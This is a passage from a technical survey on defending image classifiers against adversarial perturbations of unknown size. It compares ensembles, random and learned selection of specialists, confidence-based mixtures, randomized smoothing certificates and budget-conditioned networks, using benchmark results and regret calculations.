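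This happens because there are only two feature strengths. Suppose instead that there are three groups of features, with means 1.5, 0.4 and 0.15, and three specialists, tuned to budgets of 0, 0.15 and 0.4. On an input where the values in the three groups add up to 1, −6 and 8, the specialists' scores are 0.3, −0.15 and 1.1. The middle specialist classifies the input as −, but the other two outvote it, so the result is +. With three strengths, there may be no specialist that matches the vote on every input, although the vote need not be better than the best specialist.

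Voting is useful only if the voters fail under different changes to the input. Suppose three classifiers vote between two classes, and A is the best of the three at the true budget. The vote gains on inputs where the adversary can fool A but no single change fools two voters. It loses on inputs where A is safe but one change fools both of the others. The vote beats A only if the gains outnumber the losses.

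Classifiers tuned to different budgets are poorly suited to voting when the attack is large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-20 fools three of the five networks on most images: 100% for the network trained at 0, 79.5% for the one at 1/255 and 71.3% for the one at 2/255. These three form a majority, so the vote depends on the attack failing to fool all of them at once.

### Mixing block sizes

A defender using the block votes from the previous section might also want voters of different sizes, since small blocks tolerate more changed features and large blocks are more accurate without an attack. Mesterharm and colleagues mention this idea but do not test it, and they see no "compelling reason" to use a wide range of sizes. They argue that if many voters are accurate with few features, adding voters that use many more features only weakens the guarantee. They make an exception for blocks whose sizes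 differ by one feature, which is useful when the features do not divide evenly.

A small example suggests that they are mostly right. In this example, the two ensembles from the earlier 100-feature example, twenty small voters and five large ones, vote together on a two-class problem. Each small voter has a weight of 1 and each large one has a weight of u. Changing one feature spoils one small voter and one large one.

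Suppose again that the small voters split 17 to 3 for the correct label, which six changes reduce to 11 to 9, and that all five large voters are right. The same six changes can also spoil all five large voters, putting a weight of 5u behind the wrong label, which overturns the result if u is above 0.4. If u is below 0.4, the large voters have less than two votes between them, so they can break a 10–10 tie but cannot correct an 11–9 mistake by the small ones. Any weight that lets the large voters do more than break ties therefore means that the vote no longer tolerates six changes on the first input.

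A defender who expects few attacks might accept this. The weight u then replaces the block size as the parameter the defender has to set without knowing k.

### Two ensembles measured on CIFAR-10

Hou and Liu measured a plain ensemble and MoRE under PGD-20. MoRE, from *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021), combines networks to handle several kinds of perturbation. Accuracies are percentages, budgets are in units of 1/255, and we calculated the worst regret against the envelope of the five specialists.

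| Combination | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.5 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 49.9 | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| MoRE | 84.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 63.1 | 41.2 | 10.6 |

The ensemble does well without an attack and slightly beats every specialist at 1/255. At 8/255 its accuracy is 20.1%, compared with 43.1% for the specialist trained at that budget. Overall it performs very similarly to the single network trained at 1/255, although it has five times as many parameters. Its worst regret, 23.0 points, is more than three times that of the network trained at 4/255.

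Hou and Liu do not state how the ensemble combines its members or whether they adapted the attack to it. Its parameter count matches five ResNet-18 networks, so the members are presumably the five specialists. The accuracies are a clue to how they were combined. If the networks trained at larger budgets withstood every attack that those trained at smaller budgets withstand, an equal majority vote would be at least as accurate as the middle network, trained at 2/255. That network's accuracy is 61.4% at 4/255 and 28.7% at 8/255, and the ensemble's is 11.5 and 8.6 points lower.

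The ensemble's poor result would be easier to explain if it averaged the networks' output scores than if it took a majority vote. When attacked, a lightly trained network may be extremely confident in a wrong label, and its score can then outweigh those of the robust networks. This is a guess, but if the ensemble did average scores, its poor result is little evidence about voting.

Averaging and voting can have very different error rates. If five networks each fail on a separate 10% of inputs, a majority vote is never wrong, because at most one network fails on any input. But if the failing network is always confident enough to outweigh the other four, the average score is wrong on 50% of inputs, five times the error of any member. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that averaging scores has no worst-case guarantee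 and can do worse than the least robust member. They add that this does not make averaging inherently more vulnerable.

MoRE's accuracy profile is nearly the opposite of the ensemble's. Its accuracy is close to that of the specialist trained at 8/255, but half a point higher without an attack and 2 to 3 points lower under every attack. In this comparison, MoRE therefore performed slightly worse than that single network despite being five times the size. Hou and Liu do not describe which experts they used, so the result may not reflect what the method can do with experts chosen for this problem.

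### Votes among networks tuned to the same budget

Voting has worked better when all the members are tuned to the same budget. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, combined three CIFAR-10 networks that resist attacks of about 8/255. One used standard adversarial training with PGD, and the others used TRADES and MART, two variants with different loss functions. The best member, MART, had a robust accuracy of 54.9%. A majority vote reached 57.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Summing the output scores gave only 51.9%, below two of the three members.

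Devvrit and colleagues looked into why the sum did so badly. On the images altered to fool the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were right about two thirds of the time, while the PGD network was right only 48.8% of the time. Most of the altered images fooled only one network, usually the PGD one, and the fooled network's scores were large enough to decide the sum.

A majority vote has no gradient to follow, so Devvrit and colleagues built an adaptive attack for it. At each step, the attack considers the networks that still classify the image correctly, picks the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability, and changes the image slightly to fool it. It stops once the vote is wrong. With AutoAttack computing the steps, this lowered the vote's accuracy to 57.3%, while the same version of AutoAttack aimed at the networks' summed scores left it at 65.2%. Using only the second attack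 would have overstated the vote's robust accuracy by about 8 points. Hou and Liu's ensemble figures could also be too high if the attack did not fit the way they combined the networks.

The ensemble was more robust when its members were trained by different methods. Three TRADES networks with different random starting points reached 54.9%, less than a point above a single TRADES network. Replacing one of them with the PGD network raised this to 56.0%, even though the PGD network is about 7 points less robust than the one it replaced. Devvrit and colleagues also compared the directions in which an attack changes an image for different networks. The average cosine of the angle between these directions was 0.49 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD network, so a change that fools one network is less likely to fool the other when the two were trained by different methods.

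This was a leading result in 2020, when the best public network trained without additional data had a robust accuracy of 56.2%. Adding four other networks to the PGD, TRADES and MART ones and choosing the best three of the seven raised the vote's accuracy to 59.8%. By 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag had reported that a single larger network could match the robustness of a leading score-averaging ensemble with the same amount of computation. A defender with spare computing power therefore no longer has an obvious reason to use it on an ensemble.

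Such votes also do not address the unknown budget. All the members are tuned to 8/255, and Devvrit and colleagues tested the vote only at that budget, so the results do not show whether the vote loses less accuracy than a single network when the true budget is smaller.

### Choosing a specialist at random

A defender can also draw one specialist at random for each input and use its answer, which takes one network evaluation instead of five. Let pᵢ be the probability of drawing specialist i. In the worst case, the adversary knows which specialist will handle the input. The expected error at each budget is then the average of the specialists' robust errors, weighted by pᵢ, and the regret is the same weighted average of their regrets.

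Choosing the probabilities pᵢ is a zero-sum game. The defender picks them, an opponent picks the true budget, and the defender's loss is the regret at that budget. Linear programming finds the best probabilities. For the ResNet-18 specialists on CIFAR-10, the solution sends 99.5% of inputs to the network trained at 4/255 and the rest to the one trained at 2/255, which lowers the worst regret from 6.58 to 6.57 points.

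The gain is so small because the 4/255 network already has nearly equal regrets without an attack and at 8/255. Moving inputs to a network trained against a smaller budget lowers the regret without an attack but raises the regret at 8/255 by three times as much. With AutoAttack, the regrets are less balanced, at 6.6 points without an attack and 4.5 at 8/255, and sending 18% of inputs to the 2/255 network lowers the worst regret to 6.1.

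Randomizing is more useful when the defender has no network trained at a budget near the best compromise. Without Hou and Liu's 4/255 network, the smallest worst regret for a single network under PGD-20 would be 11.0 points, from training at 8/255. A nearly even mixture of the 2/255 and 8/255 networks lowers this to 7.4 points, though training the 4/255 network is still better.

### Keeping the choice hidden

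If the adversary knows the probabilities but not which specialist was drawn, it must choose one change before the draw. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study this as a game on a single input, in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks a change within the budget. To find the equilibrium, they start from equal probabilities, compute the change that does the most damage on average, shift probability towards the classifiers that withstand it, and repeat.

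A hidden choice helps only on inputs where the adversary can fool each of two specialists but has no single change that fools both. There it has to gamble. Let q be the share of such inputs, and let R₁ and R₂ be the two specialists' robust errors at the true budget. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that drawing each specialist half the time gives an error of

½(R₁ + R₂ − q).

This is lower than the error of the better specialist exactly when q is greater than the difference between R₁ and R₂. In that case, equal probabilities are the best choice at that budget. Otherwise, it is best to use the better specialist every time. Mixing therefore rarely helps when one classifier is much better than the other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the errors of the undefended network and the one trained at 8/255 differ by 43.1 points. Mixing them would help at that budget only if q exceeded 43.1%, which is about three quarters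 of the images on which the trained network fails.

A defender who cares about several budgets can gain from a smaller q, because members trained at smaller budgets also improve accuracy without an attack. An even mixture of the networks trained at 2/255 and 4/255 has a regret of 5.3 points without an attack, whether or not the draw is hidden, since its error is the average of the two networks' errors. At 8/255 the two networks' average regret is 10.5 points, and hiding the draw reduces this by q/2. If q were above 7.8%, the mixture's worst regret would be below the 4/255 network's 6.6 points. Hou and Liu did not measure q, so it is unclear whether their networks differ enough for this.

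Measured gains for networks tuned to the same budget are modest. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255. One network had a robust accuracy of 48.7%, and choosing at random among four networks that differed only in their random starting points raised this to 51.4%. Their method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the random mixture built so far. It reached 52.1%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.5%. In theory, four networks this robust could have a combined error as low as 12.8% if no change to an input fooled more than one of them. The independently trained networks had a measured error of 48.6%, so changes that fool one network evidently tend to fool the others.

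Earlier claims for randomized defences were much more optimistic. A 2020 method used an adversarially trained network 90% of the time and a network that an adversary could always fool the other 10%. Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem rules out such a split as the single best choice for two classifiers. The high reported accuracies came from attacks that missed damaging changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), also by Dbouk and Shanbhag, calls an attack consistent if, whenever all members classify an input correctly and some allowed change would fool at least one of them, the attack finds such a change. Inconsistent attacks make a randomized ensemble look more robust than it is. Their improved attack broke the 2020 defence by a large margin.

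Even a good attack may miss the most damaging change, so the robust accuracies reported for random choices are upper estimates too. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding this change is computationally hard in general when the number of linear classifiers grows with the number of features. The reported accuracies are also for an adversary who gets only one attempt. If a change fools one of two equally likely specialists and the defender picks again at random each time, an adversary who submits it three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

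## Selecting a classifier or noise level for each input

A selector estimates how strongly an adversary has altered the received input x′ and sends it to the specialist fᵢ tuned to about that budget. The defence then returns fᵢ(x′). A vote instead runs every specialist on every input, including specialists that are likely to fail on it.

With Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 networks, a perfect selector would send unattacked images to the undefended network and images attacked at 8/255 to the network trained at 8/255. Accuracy would be 95.1% without an attack and 43.1% at 8/255, with no regret at either budget. How close a real selector comes to these accuracies depends on whether the adversary can hide the size of the attack.

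### Large attacks that look small

The selector does not have access to the original input x, so it cannot measure the change directly. An adversary with a large budget gains nothing by making a small change, because the specialist for small budgets is built to handle it. The selector fails when a large change leaves the input looking unattacked or only lightly attacked, because it then picks a specialist that cannot withstand a change of that size.

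A selector and its specialists together form a single classifier, so they have the same limits as any other classifier. In the two-point example, no selector can distinguish an attacked 0 from an unattacked 1.

A selector can even do worse than each of its specialists, because an attack only has to fool the specialist that the selector picks. In the earlier example of five networks that each fail on a separate 10% of inputs, a majority vote is never wrong, but an adversary who controls the selector's choice can make the selector wrong on half of the inputs.

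The two kinds of selection error also reduce accuracy by different amounts. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the selector misclassifies 10% of unattacked images as attacked, ordinary accuracy falls by about 1.1 points, assuming those images are typical. If the adversary can get 10% of the images attacked at 8/255 sent to the undefended network, accuracy at 8/255 falls by about 4.3 points. A defender should therefore set the selector to flag an attack on weak evidence, unless attacks are rare.

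The Gaussian example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones shows that selection may gain little. The specialists tuned to ε = 0 and ε = 0.3 disagree only when the weak features outweigh the strong one. Suppose a selector uses the first specialist when the disagreement is so large that the input is more likely unattacked than attacked, and the second otherwise. Its error is 5.2% without an attack and 12.4% at ε = 0.3. A single linear rule with the same error without an attack has 12.9% error at ε = 0.3, only half a percentage point more than the selector.

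Selection can help more if damaging changes leave traces that the adversary cannot remove within the budget, or if a robust classifier's confidence indicates, even under attack, when its answer is right.

### A trained selector for types of attack

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* proposes MultiBN, a defence that chooses among types of attack rather than budgets. It relies on batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in the training data. Attacked videos produce different averages and spreads from unattacked ones, so MultiBN shares all other parameters but keeps separate sets of these layers for unattacked videos, videos with small changes to every pixel, and videos with changes confined to a rectangle. A smaller network, trained to recognise attacks, estimates each video's type and weights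 the outputs of the three sets accordingly.

The table gives percentage accuracies on a dataset of human action videos. In the first row, the experimenters chose the correct set of layers by hand. The last row shows a network with a single set of layers, trained on unattacked videos and both known attacks. None of the networks was trained on altered borders or scattered pixels.

| Defence | No attack | Every pixel | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
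|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBN, chosen by hand | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| MultiBN, automatic | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |
| Single set of layers | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 |

Automatic selection beats the single set of layers in every column, but its ordinary accuracy is 9.5 points lower than with selection by hand. Wrong choices may not explain the whole gap, because the automatic version also trains the selector and the classifier together.

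In the experiments, accuracy is 21.3% when the attack on every pixel targets the layers for unattacked videos and the network uses those layers, compared with 46.4% for the correct layers. An adversary might therefore halve the accuracy by making such an attack look like an unattacked video. This is harder than attacking the layers alone, because the same change must also fool the selector.

The joint attack from the first section tries to fool both the selector and the classifier, but its results may be weak only because it searches poorly. The main experiments also give each attack only five steps. A more convincing test would look for changes that make the selector choose the layers meant for unattacked videos, and then pick the change that most increases the classifier's loss.

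Selecting a budget is probably harder than selecting a type of attack. An altered rectangle looks very different from faint noise over the whole image, but changes of 2/255 and 4/255 differ only in strength.

### Using the robust network's confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, avoid a separate selector. They combine an accurate standard network with a robust one, using the robust network's confidence to decide between them. If gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the standard and robust networks give to label i, the mixture gives it

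(1 − α)·gᵢ(x) + α·hᵢ(x),

where α is between ½ and 1. It returns the label with the highest mixed probability.

Standard networks are often very confident in their mistakes under attack, which makes their confidence misleading. MixedNUTS discards it by setting gᵢ to 1 for the standard network's chosen label and 0 for all others. When the networks disagree, the mixture outputs the robust network's label if the robust network's probability hᵢ for that label exceeds its probability for the standard network's label by more than (1 − α)/α. The mixture therefore acts as a selector that chooses between the two networks by applying a threshold to the robust network's confidence.

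Bai and colleagues found that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Their correct answers under attack even tend to be more confident than their mistakes on unattacked images. A threshold on the robust network's confidence can therefore let the standard network correct many of those mistakes without often overruling correct answers under attack.

MixedNUTS widens the gap in confidence by transforming the robust network's output scores before converting them to probabilities. It first rescales the scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1. On CIFAR-100, each rescaled score z then becomes

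0.612 · clamp(z − 2.14)^3.57,

where the clamp leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative values close to zero. (The power keeps the sign of any small negative value.) If the top two scores are 5 and 2.8, they become about 26 and 0.05, and the leading label gets nearly all the probability. If they are 3 and 2.8, they become 0.16 and 0.05, and the leading label is only about 0.1 percentage points ahead. With α = 0.986 the threshold is 1.4 points, so the standard network decides.

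The transformation needs no further training of either network. Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once on a small set of images and then try 512 combinations of the three constants. For each combination, they set α so that 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack stay above the threshold. They choose the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust network's mistakes on unattacked images above the threshold. Lowering the 98.5% figure increases accuracy on unattacked images but reduces robustness.

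The table shows the results in per cent. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacked columns show results under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. The standard networks have 0% accuracy under attack.

| Images | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Mixture, no attack | Robust, attacked | Mixture, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 | 93.27 | 95.19 | 71.07 | 69.71 |
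| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 75.22 | 83.08 | 42.67 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 | 78.92 | 81.48 | 59.56 | 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.86 points of ordinary accuracy over the robust network and loses 0.87 points under attack. Its worst regret relative to the better of the two networks at each budget is 8.3 points, about half the robust network's 16.2. The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the robust networks have less ordinary accuracy to recover. The CIFAR-100 mixture has nearly twice as many parameters as the robust network and needs about 39% more computation per image.

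These results cover only two budgets, zero and the one used for the attack. On images where the standard network decides, a very small attack may change the answer. Hou and Liu's undefended CIFAR-10 network had only 8.9% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Much of the gain in ordinary accuracy could therefore vanish under attacks far smaller than the one the robust network can withstand. A defender who does not know the budget should also measure accuracy at small budgets before relying on the mixture.

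### Attacking the mixture

The mixture partly protects against imitation. If the robust network gives the correct label with a lead of at least (1 − α)/α under every change within the budget, then the correct label's mixed probability is at least as high as any other label's, even if the standard network is wrong. To exploit the standard network's mistake, the adversary has to reduce the robust network's lead, which the robust network's training makes difficult.

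The accuracies in the table are still measured by running attacks, and the standard network's all-or-nothing choice of label provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack. The clamp causes a similar problem for the robust network where it flattens the scores.

Bai and colleagues therefore compute the gradients on a smoother substitute for the mixture. The substitute restores the standard network's actual probabilities and takes 90% of the robust network's contribution from its untransformed scores. They then test each altered image on the real mixture. AutoAttack also includes a random search that needs no gradients.

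On CIFAR-100, this lowered the measured accuracy to 41.80%. When the stand-in used only the transformed scores for the robust network, the measured accuracy was 42.97%, and the random search found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, compared with none for the better stand-in. This is good evidence that hidden gradients do not explain the result, although an attack with a different strategy might still lower the accuracy further.

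An earlier method from the same group, adaptive smoothing, trains an extra network to set the mixing weight for each image. With the same two networks on CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% accuracy without an attack and 38.72% under attack. Compared with MixedNUTS, it gains 2.1 points without an attack but loses 3.1 points under attack.

### Randomized smoothing and its noise level

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it and gives certificates against changes of limited Euclidean length. It works with any classifier f and adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.

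To derive the certificate, suppose there are two labels and f gives label A to a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. When the adversary moves x by δ, the noisy copies also move by δ. The certificate must hold for every f that fits the known value of p, including the one for which this move most reduces the fraction of copies labeled A.

Both clouds have the same shape, so the ratio of their densities at any point depends only on the position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since a fraction p of the original cloud lies on the A side, the boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. After the move, the fraction on the A side is

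Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half as long as the length of δ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, an input for which p = 0.99 is safe up to a radius of about 1.16. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this result and showed that no larger radius is possible if p is all one knows about f. For more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the top label's share and p_B is the runner-up's.

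In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius even when all the copies agree. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound on p is at most 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at several noise levels and reported the best one for each radius. A radius of 1 allows a change of 25 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000.

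| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

They also report a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for σ = 0.5. That must be a mistake, because σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.9 with their sample size. The figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.

If so, σ = 0.5 has the smallest worst regret of the three levels, 19 points, over these four radii and the case of no attack. σ = 0.25 has a regret of 37 points at radius 1, where it can certify nothing, and σ = 1 loses 23 points of ordinary accuracy. As with the block votes, the regrets under attack are in guaranteed accuracy only.

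Later training methods improved the certificates. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reported 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 for a network of the same size with σ = 0.5, but the network's ordinary accuracy was still only about 57%.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Using little noise for inputs near the boundary between two classes and more for inputs far from it would be an improvement, but the plain formula for the certificate would then guarantee nothing. Its derivation assumes that x and the altered input x′ receive the same amount of noise, σ. If σ depends on the input, the adversary's change can also alter σ.

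Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that several earlier methods made this mistake by searching for the best σ for each test image and then reporting the radius from the plain formula. They call those methods' results untrustworthy.

The problem is severe because noise in many dimensions has an almost fixed length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7, which typically varies by only about 0.35. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. A classifier could answer A whenever the noisy copy is more than 26.3 from x and B otherwise. It would then label almost all copies A at σ = 0.5 and almost all copies B at σ = 0.45, even though x has not changed. A real network is unlikely to behave like this, but a certificate based only on p must also hold for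 classifiers that do.

Súkeník and colleagues prove a limit on how much σ may vary. Let σ₀ be the noise at x, σ₁ a smaller level at x′, and N the number of coordinates. No certificate of this kind can cover x′ if

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p)/N.

The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that this condition allows. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The ImageNet figures assume images of 256 by 256 pixels.

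| Images | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With p = 0.999 and a constant σ of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of about 1.5. If σ varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires that no image within that distance uses a σ below 0.477. The true requirement is stricter, because the table applies even when x′ equals x. The permitted difference between the noise levels of two typical images shrinks as 1/√N, so the problem is worse for larger images.

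Súkeník and colleagues also show how to obtain a valid certificate when σ changes slowly. They require that moving an input by a distance a multiplies or divides σ by at most e^(ra), for a small constant r. They then only need to check the largest and smallest σ this rule permits at each distance, because the levels in between are easier to certify. The certified radius is the distance up to which neither extreme could change the answer. Calculating it takes more work than using the plain formula, because the worst classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one.

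Their own rule sets σ from an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images tend to be far from a class boundary. With r = 0.01, a difference of 10 in that average changes σ by only about 10%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy with this rule was 85.2%, 78.0% and 67.3% at three base noise levels, compared with 85.1%, 79.2% and 67.4% for constant noise. None of the differences was statistically significant.

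Varying the noise improved certified accuracy at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because accuracy fell less abruptly at the largest radius that constant noise can certify. At 0.5, it was generally worse than constant noise. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that input-dependent noise seems to have limited potential, though they hope for better rules than their own.

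Another approach divides the input space into regions and keeps σ constant within each. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), earlier schemes of this general kind could make the classifier's answers depend on the order in which it processed the inputs. The overview calls finding the best noise distribution for datasets as large as ImageNet an open problem.

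### Certifying the selector as well

A selector is safe from imitation on a given input if the defender can prove that no allowed change will alter its decision. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, built such a scheme, called ACE, from an accurate core network without guarantees and a smaller certified network. If the selector S(x) is 1, the certified network answers, and if it is 0, the core network does:

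F(x) = S(x)·F_certified(x) + (1 − S(x))·F_core(x).

Certifying the whole defence, F, requires certifying both the selector's decision and the certified network's answer. If the selector's decision is safe up to radius 0.8 and the certified network's answer is safe up to 1.2, F is safe up to 0.8, because within that radius the adversary can neither switch the input to the core network nor change the certified network's answer.

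Müller and colleagues used deterministic certificates, which become impractical for large networks. Horváth and colleagues applied the same idea to randomized smoothing in ACES. ACES smooths both the selector and the certified network, and splits the permitted chance of error between their certificates. If the selector clearly chooses the core network, the answer has no guarantee. If the selector's choice is too close to certify, ACES returns a label only when both networks agree on it.

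ACES worked best with a selector that measures the entropy of the certified network's output, which is low when one label gets nearly all the probability. ACES sends an input to the certified network when this entropy is below a threshold θ. Like MixedNUTS, ACES relies on the robust network's confidence, but it also certifies the resulting choice of network.

The table gives results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. At θ = 0 the core network handles every image, and at θ = 1 the smoothed network does. The middle columns give certified accuracy (%) at different radii, and the regrets compare each setting with the better of these two extremes.

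| Threshold θ | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 14.6 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 26.2 |

With θ = 0.2, ACES has a worst regret of 8 points, compared with 26.2 for the smoothed network. Its ordinary accuracy is 18.2 points higher than the smoothed network's, and its certified accuracy is between 4.6 and 8 points lower. Part of the gain comes from its core network, EfficientNet-B7, which is more powerful than the ResNet-50 used as the smoothed network. Horváth and colleagues also found a smaller improvement with a ResNet-50 core.

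At θ = 0.1, accuracy drops from 80.0% without an attack to 33.6% at radius 0.25, which shows the weakness of sending inputs to an undefended network. More than half of the images have no certified selection, so even a tiny attack might change their labels. The largest regret at this setting is therefore at the smallest radius tested.

The defender still has to choose θ without knowing the budget, but can change it without retraining. Horváth and colleagues can evaluate the networks once and then calculate the accuracies for many thresholds. The noise level is harder to change, because individual smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 matched ACES only when they used the same σ as in training. Covering the same range of trade-offs without a selector would therefore take many separately trained networks.

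## One network trained for many budgets

Most of the votes and selectors described so far need several trained networks. One can instead train a single network on attacks of many sizes, which takes less compute.

### Drawing the budget at random

The simplest way to do this changes one step of adversarial training. For each training example, the algorithm draws a budget ε from a chosen distribution P and then searches for the most damaging change within that budget. Training looks for the network f that minimises

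E_(x,y) E_(ε∼P) [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

where L is the loss and E stands for an average, first over the examples and then over the draws of ε.

This is the best-average aim from the first section, with the loss replacing the error and P replacing the probabilities p(b). The network doesn't receive ε, so it has to give an altered image the same answer whatever budget the adversary had. In the Gaussian example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, training a linear rule with equal weights on the weak features would therefore amount to choosing one budget to tune it to. If budgets of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, tuning to 0.18 gives an average error of 8.3%, compared with 8.8% for the specialist tuned to 0.3.

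Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniformly drawn budgets, and the result also looks like a compromise between specialists. Its accuracy was 87.6% without an attack and 39.2% under PGD-20 at 8/255, both between the values for the specialists trained at 4/255 and 8/255. It averaged 71.2% over the five test budgets, compared with 70.6% for the 4/255 specialist, but its worst regret was higher (7.5 points compared with 6.6). This is roughly what to expect from a method that optimises an average.

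Training for average performance across budgets can also reduce accuracy at the largest budget in exchange for gains at others. In a separate comparison with budgets from 0 to 0.3, a network trained with random budgets had 84.4% ordinary accuracy but only 3.6% accuracy at 0.3. A network trained at 0.3 had 79.1% ordinary accuracy and 12.2% accuracy at 0.3.

### Adding the budget as an input

Hou and Liu's method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), takes the budget as a second input. They argue that networks trained for different budgets need conflicting features but share most of their structure, so a small adjustment to a common network should be enough for each budget.

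The defender supplies a number ε along with the image. The TCN first expands this number into a long list of values, sin(2πωε) and cos(2πωε), for many randomly drawn frequencies ω. These are Fourier features, and they make it easier for the rest of the network to respond to ε in complicated ways. A small network then turns the list into two numbers for each channel of a layer, where a channel is one of the feature maps that the layer computes. If h is the channel's output, the TCN replaces it with

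(1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε),

where Γ(ε) adjusts the scale and B(ε) adds a shift. All the other weights are the same for every budget.

In the Gaussian example, the equivalent of a network trained for many budgets is a simple rule that stores the means μᵢ once and computes the weights max(μᵢ − ε, 0) for whatever ε the defender supplies. The rule matches the specialist for every budget, as long as the defender supplies the adversary's actual budget. If the defender always supplies 0.3, the rule is the same as the specialist tuned to 0.3.

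Training also draws ε at random, but the TCN receives the value that limits the attack. Zero, meaning no attack, is drawn more often than any other budget. With N attack budgets, its probability is M/(M + N), and the attack budgets share the rest equally. The main CIFAR-10 result for ResNet-18 uses M = 3 and N = 4, so about 43% of the draws have no attack and each attack budget gets about 14%. This setting gave 93.9% ordinary accuracy and 45.2% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 92.1% and 43.5% when all five budgets were equally likely. Raising M to 4 did not improve either figure.

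The extra parts add 0.52 million parameters to the ordinary ResNet-18's 11.17 million (4.6%) and raise the computation by less than 0.1%.

The learned adjustments are small too. Hou and Liu report one scale factor per layer, and in the first modulated layer it falls from 1.032 at ε = 0 to just under 1 at ε = 8/255. The scale factor falls in all sixteen layers. They interpret this as the TCN damping features that an attack could exploit.

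They also found that changing the TCN's budget input from 0 to 8/255 alters its internal values on unattacked images much less than switching between specialists does. This is weak evidence for a shared structure, because two separately trained networks can store the same feature in different channels. The output scores are easier to compare because each belongs to a particular label. They differed by 86 for the TCN and 99 for the specialists, a much smaller gap than for the internal values.

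### Known and unknown budgets

The table shows the TCN's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 for different choices of the budget input. Test budgets are in units of 1/255, and regrets are relative to the five specialists.

| Budget input | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| Always 0 | 93.9 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 44.9 | 11.7 | 31.4 |
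| Always 1/255 | 92.9 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 58.1 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
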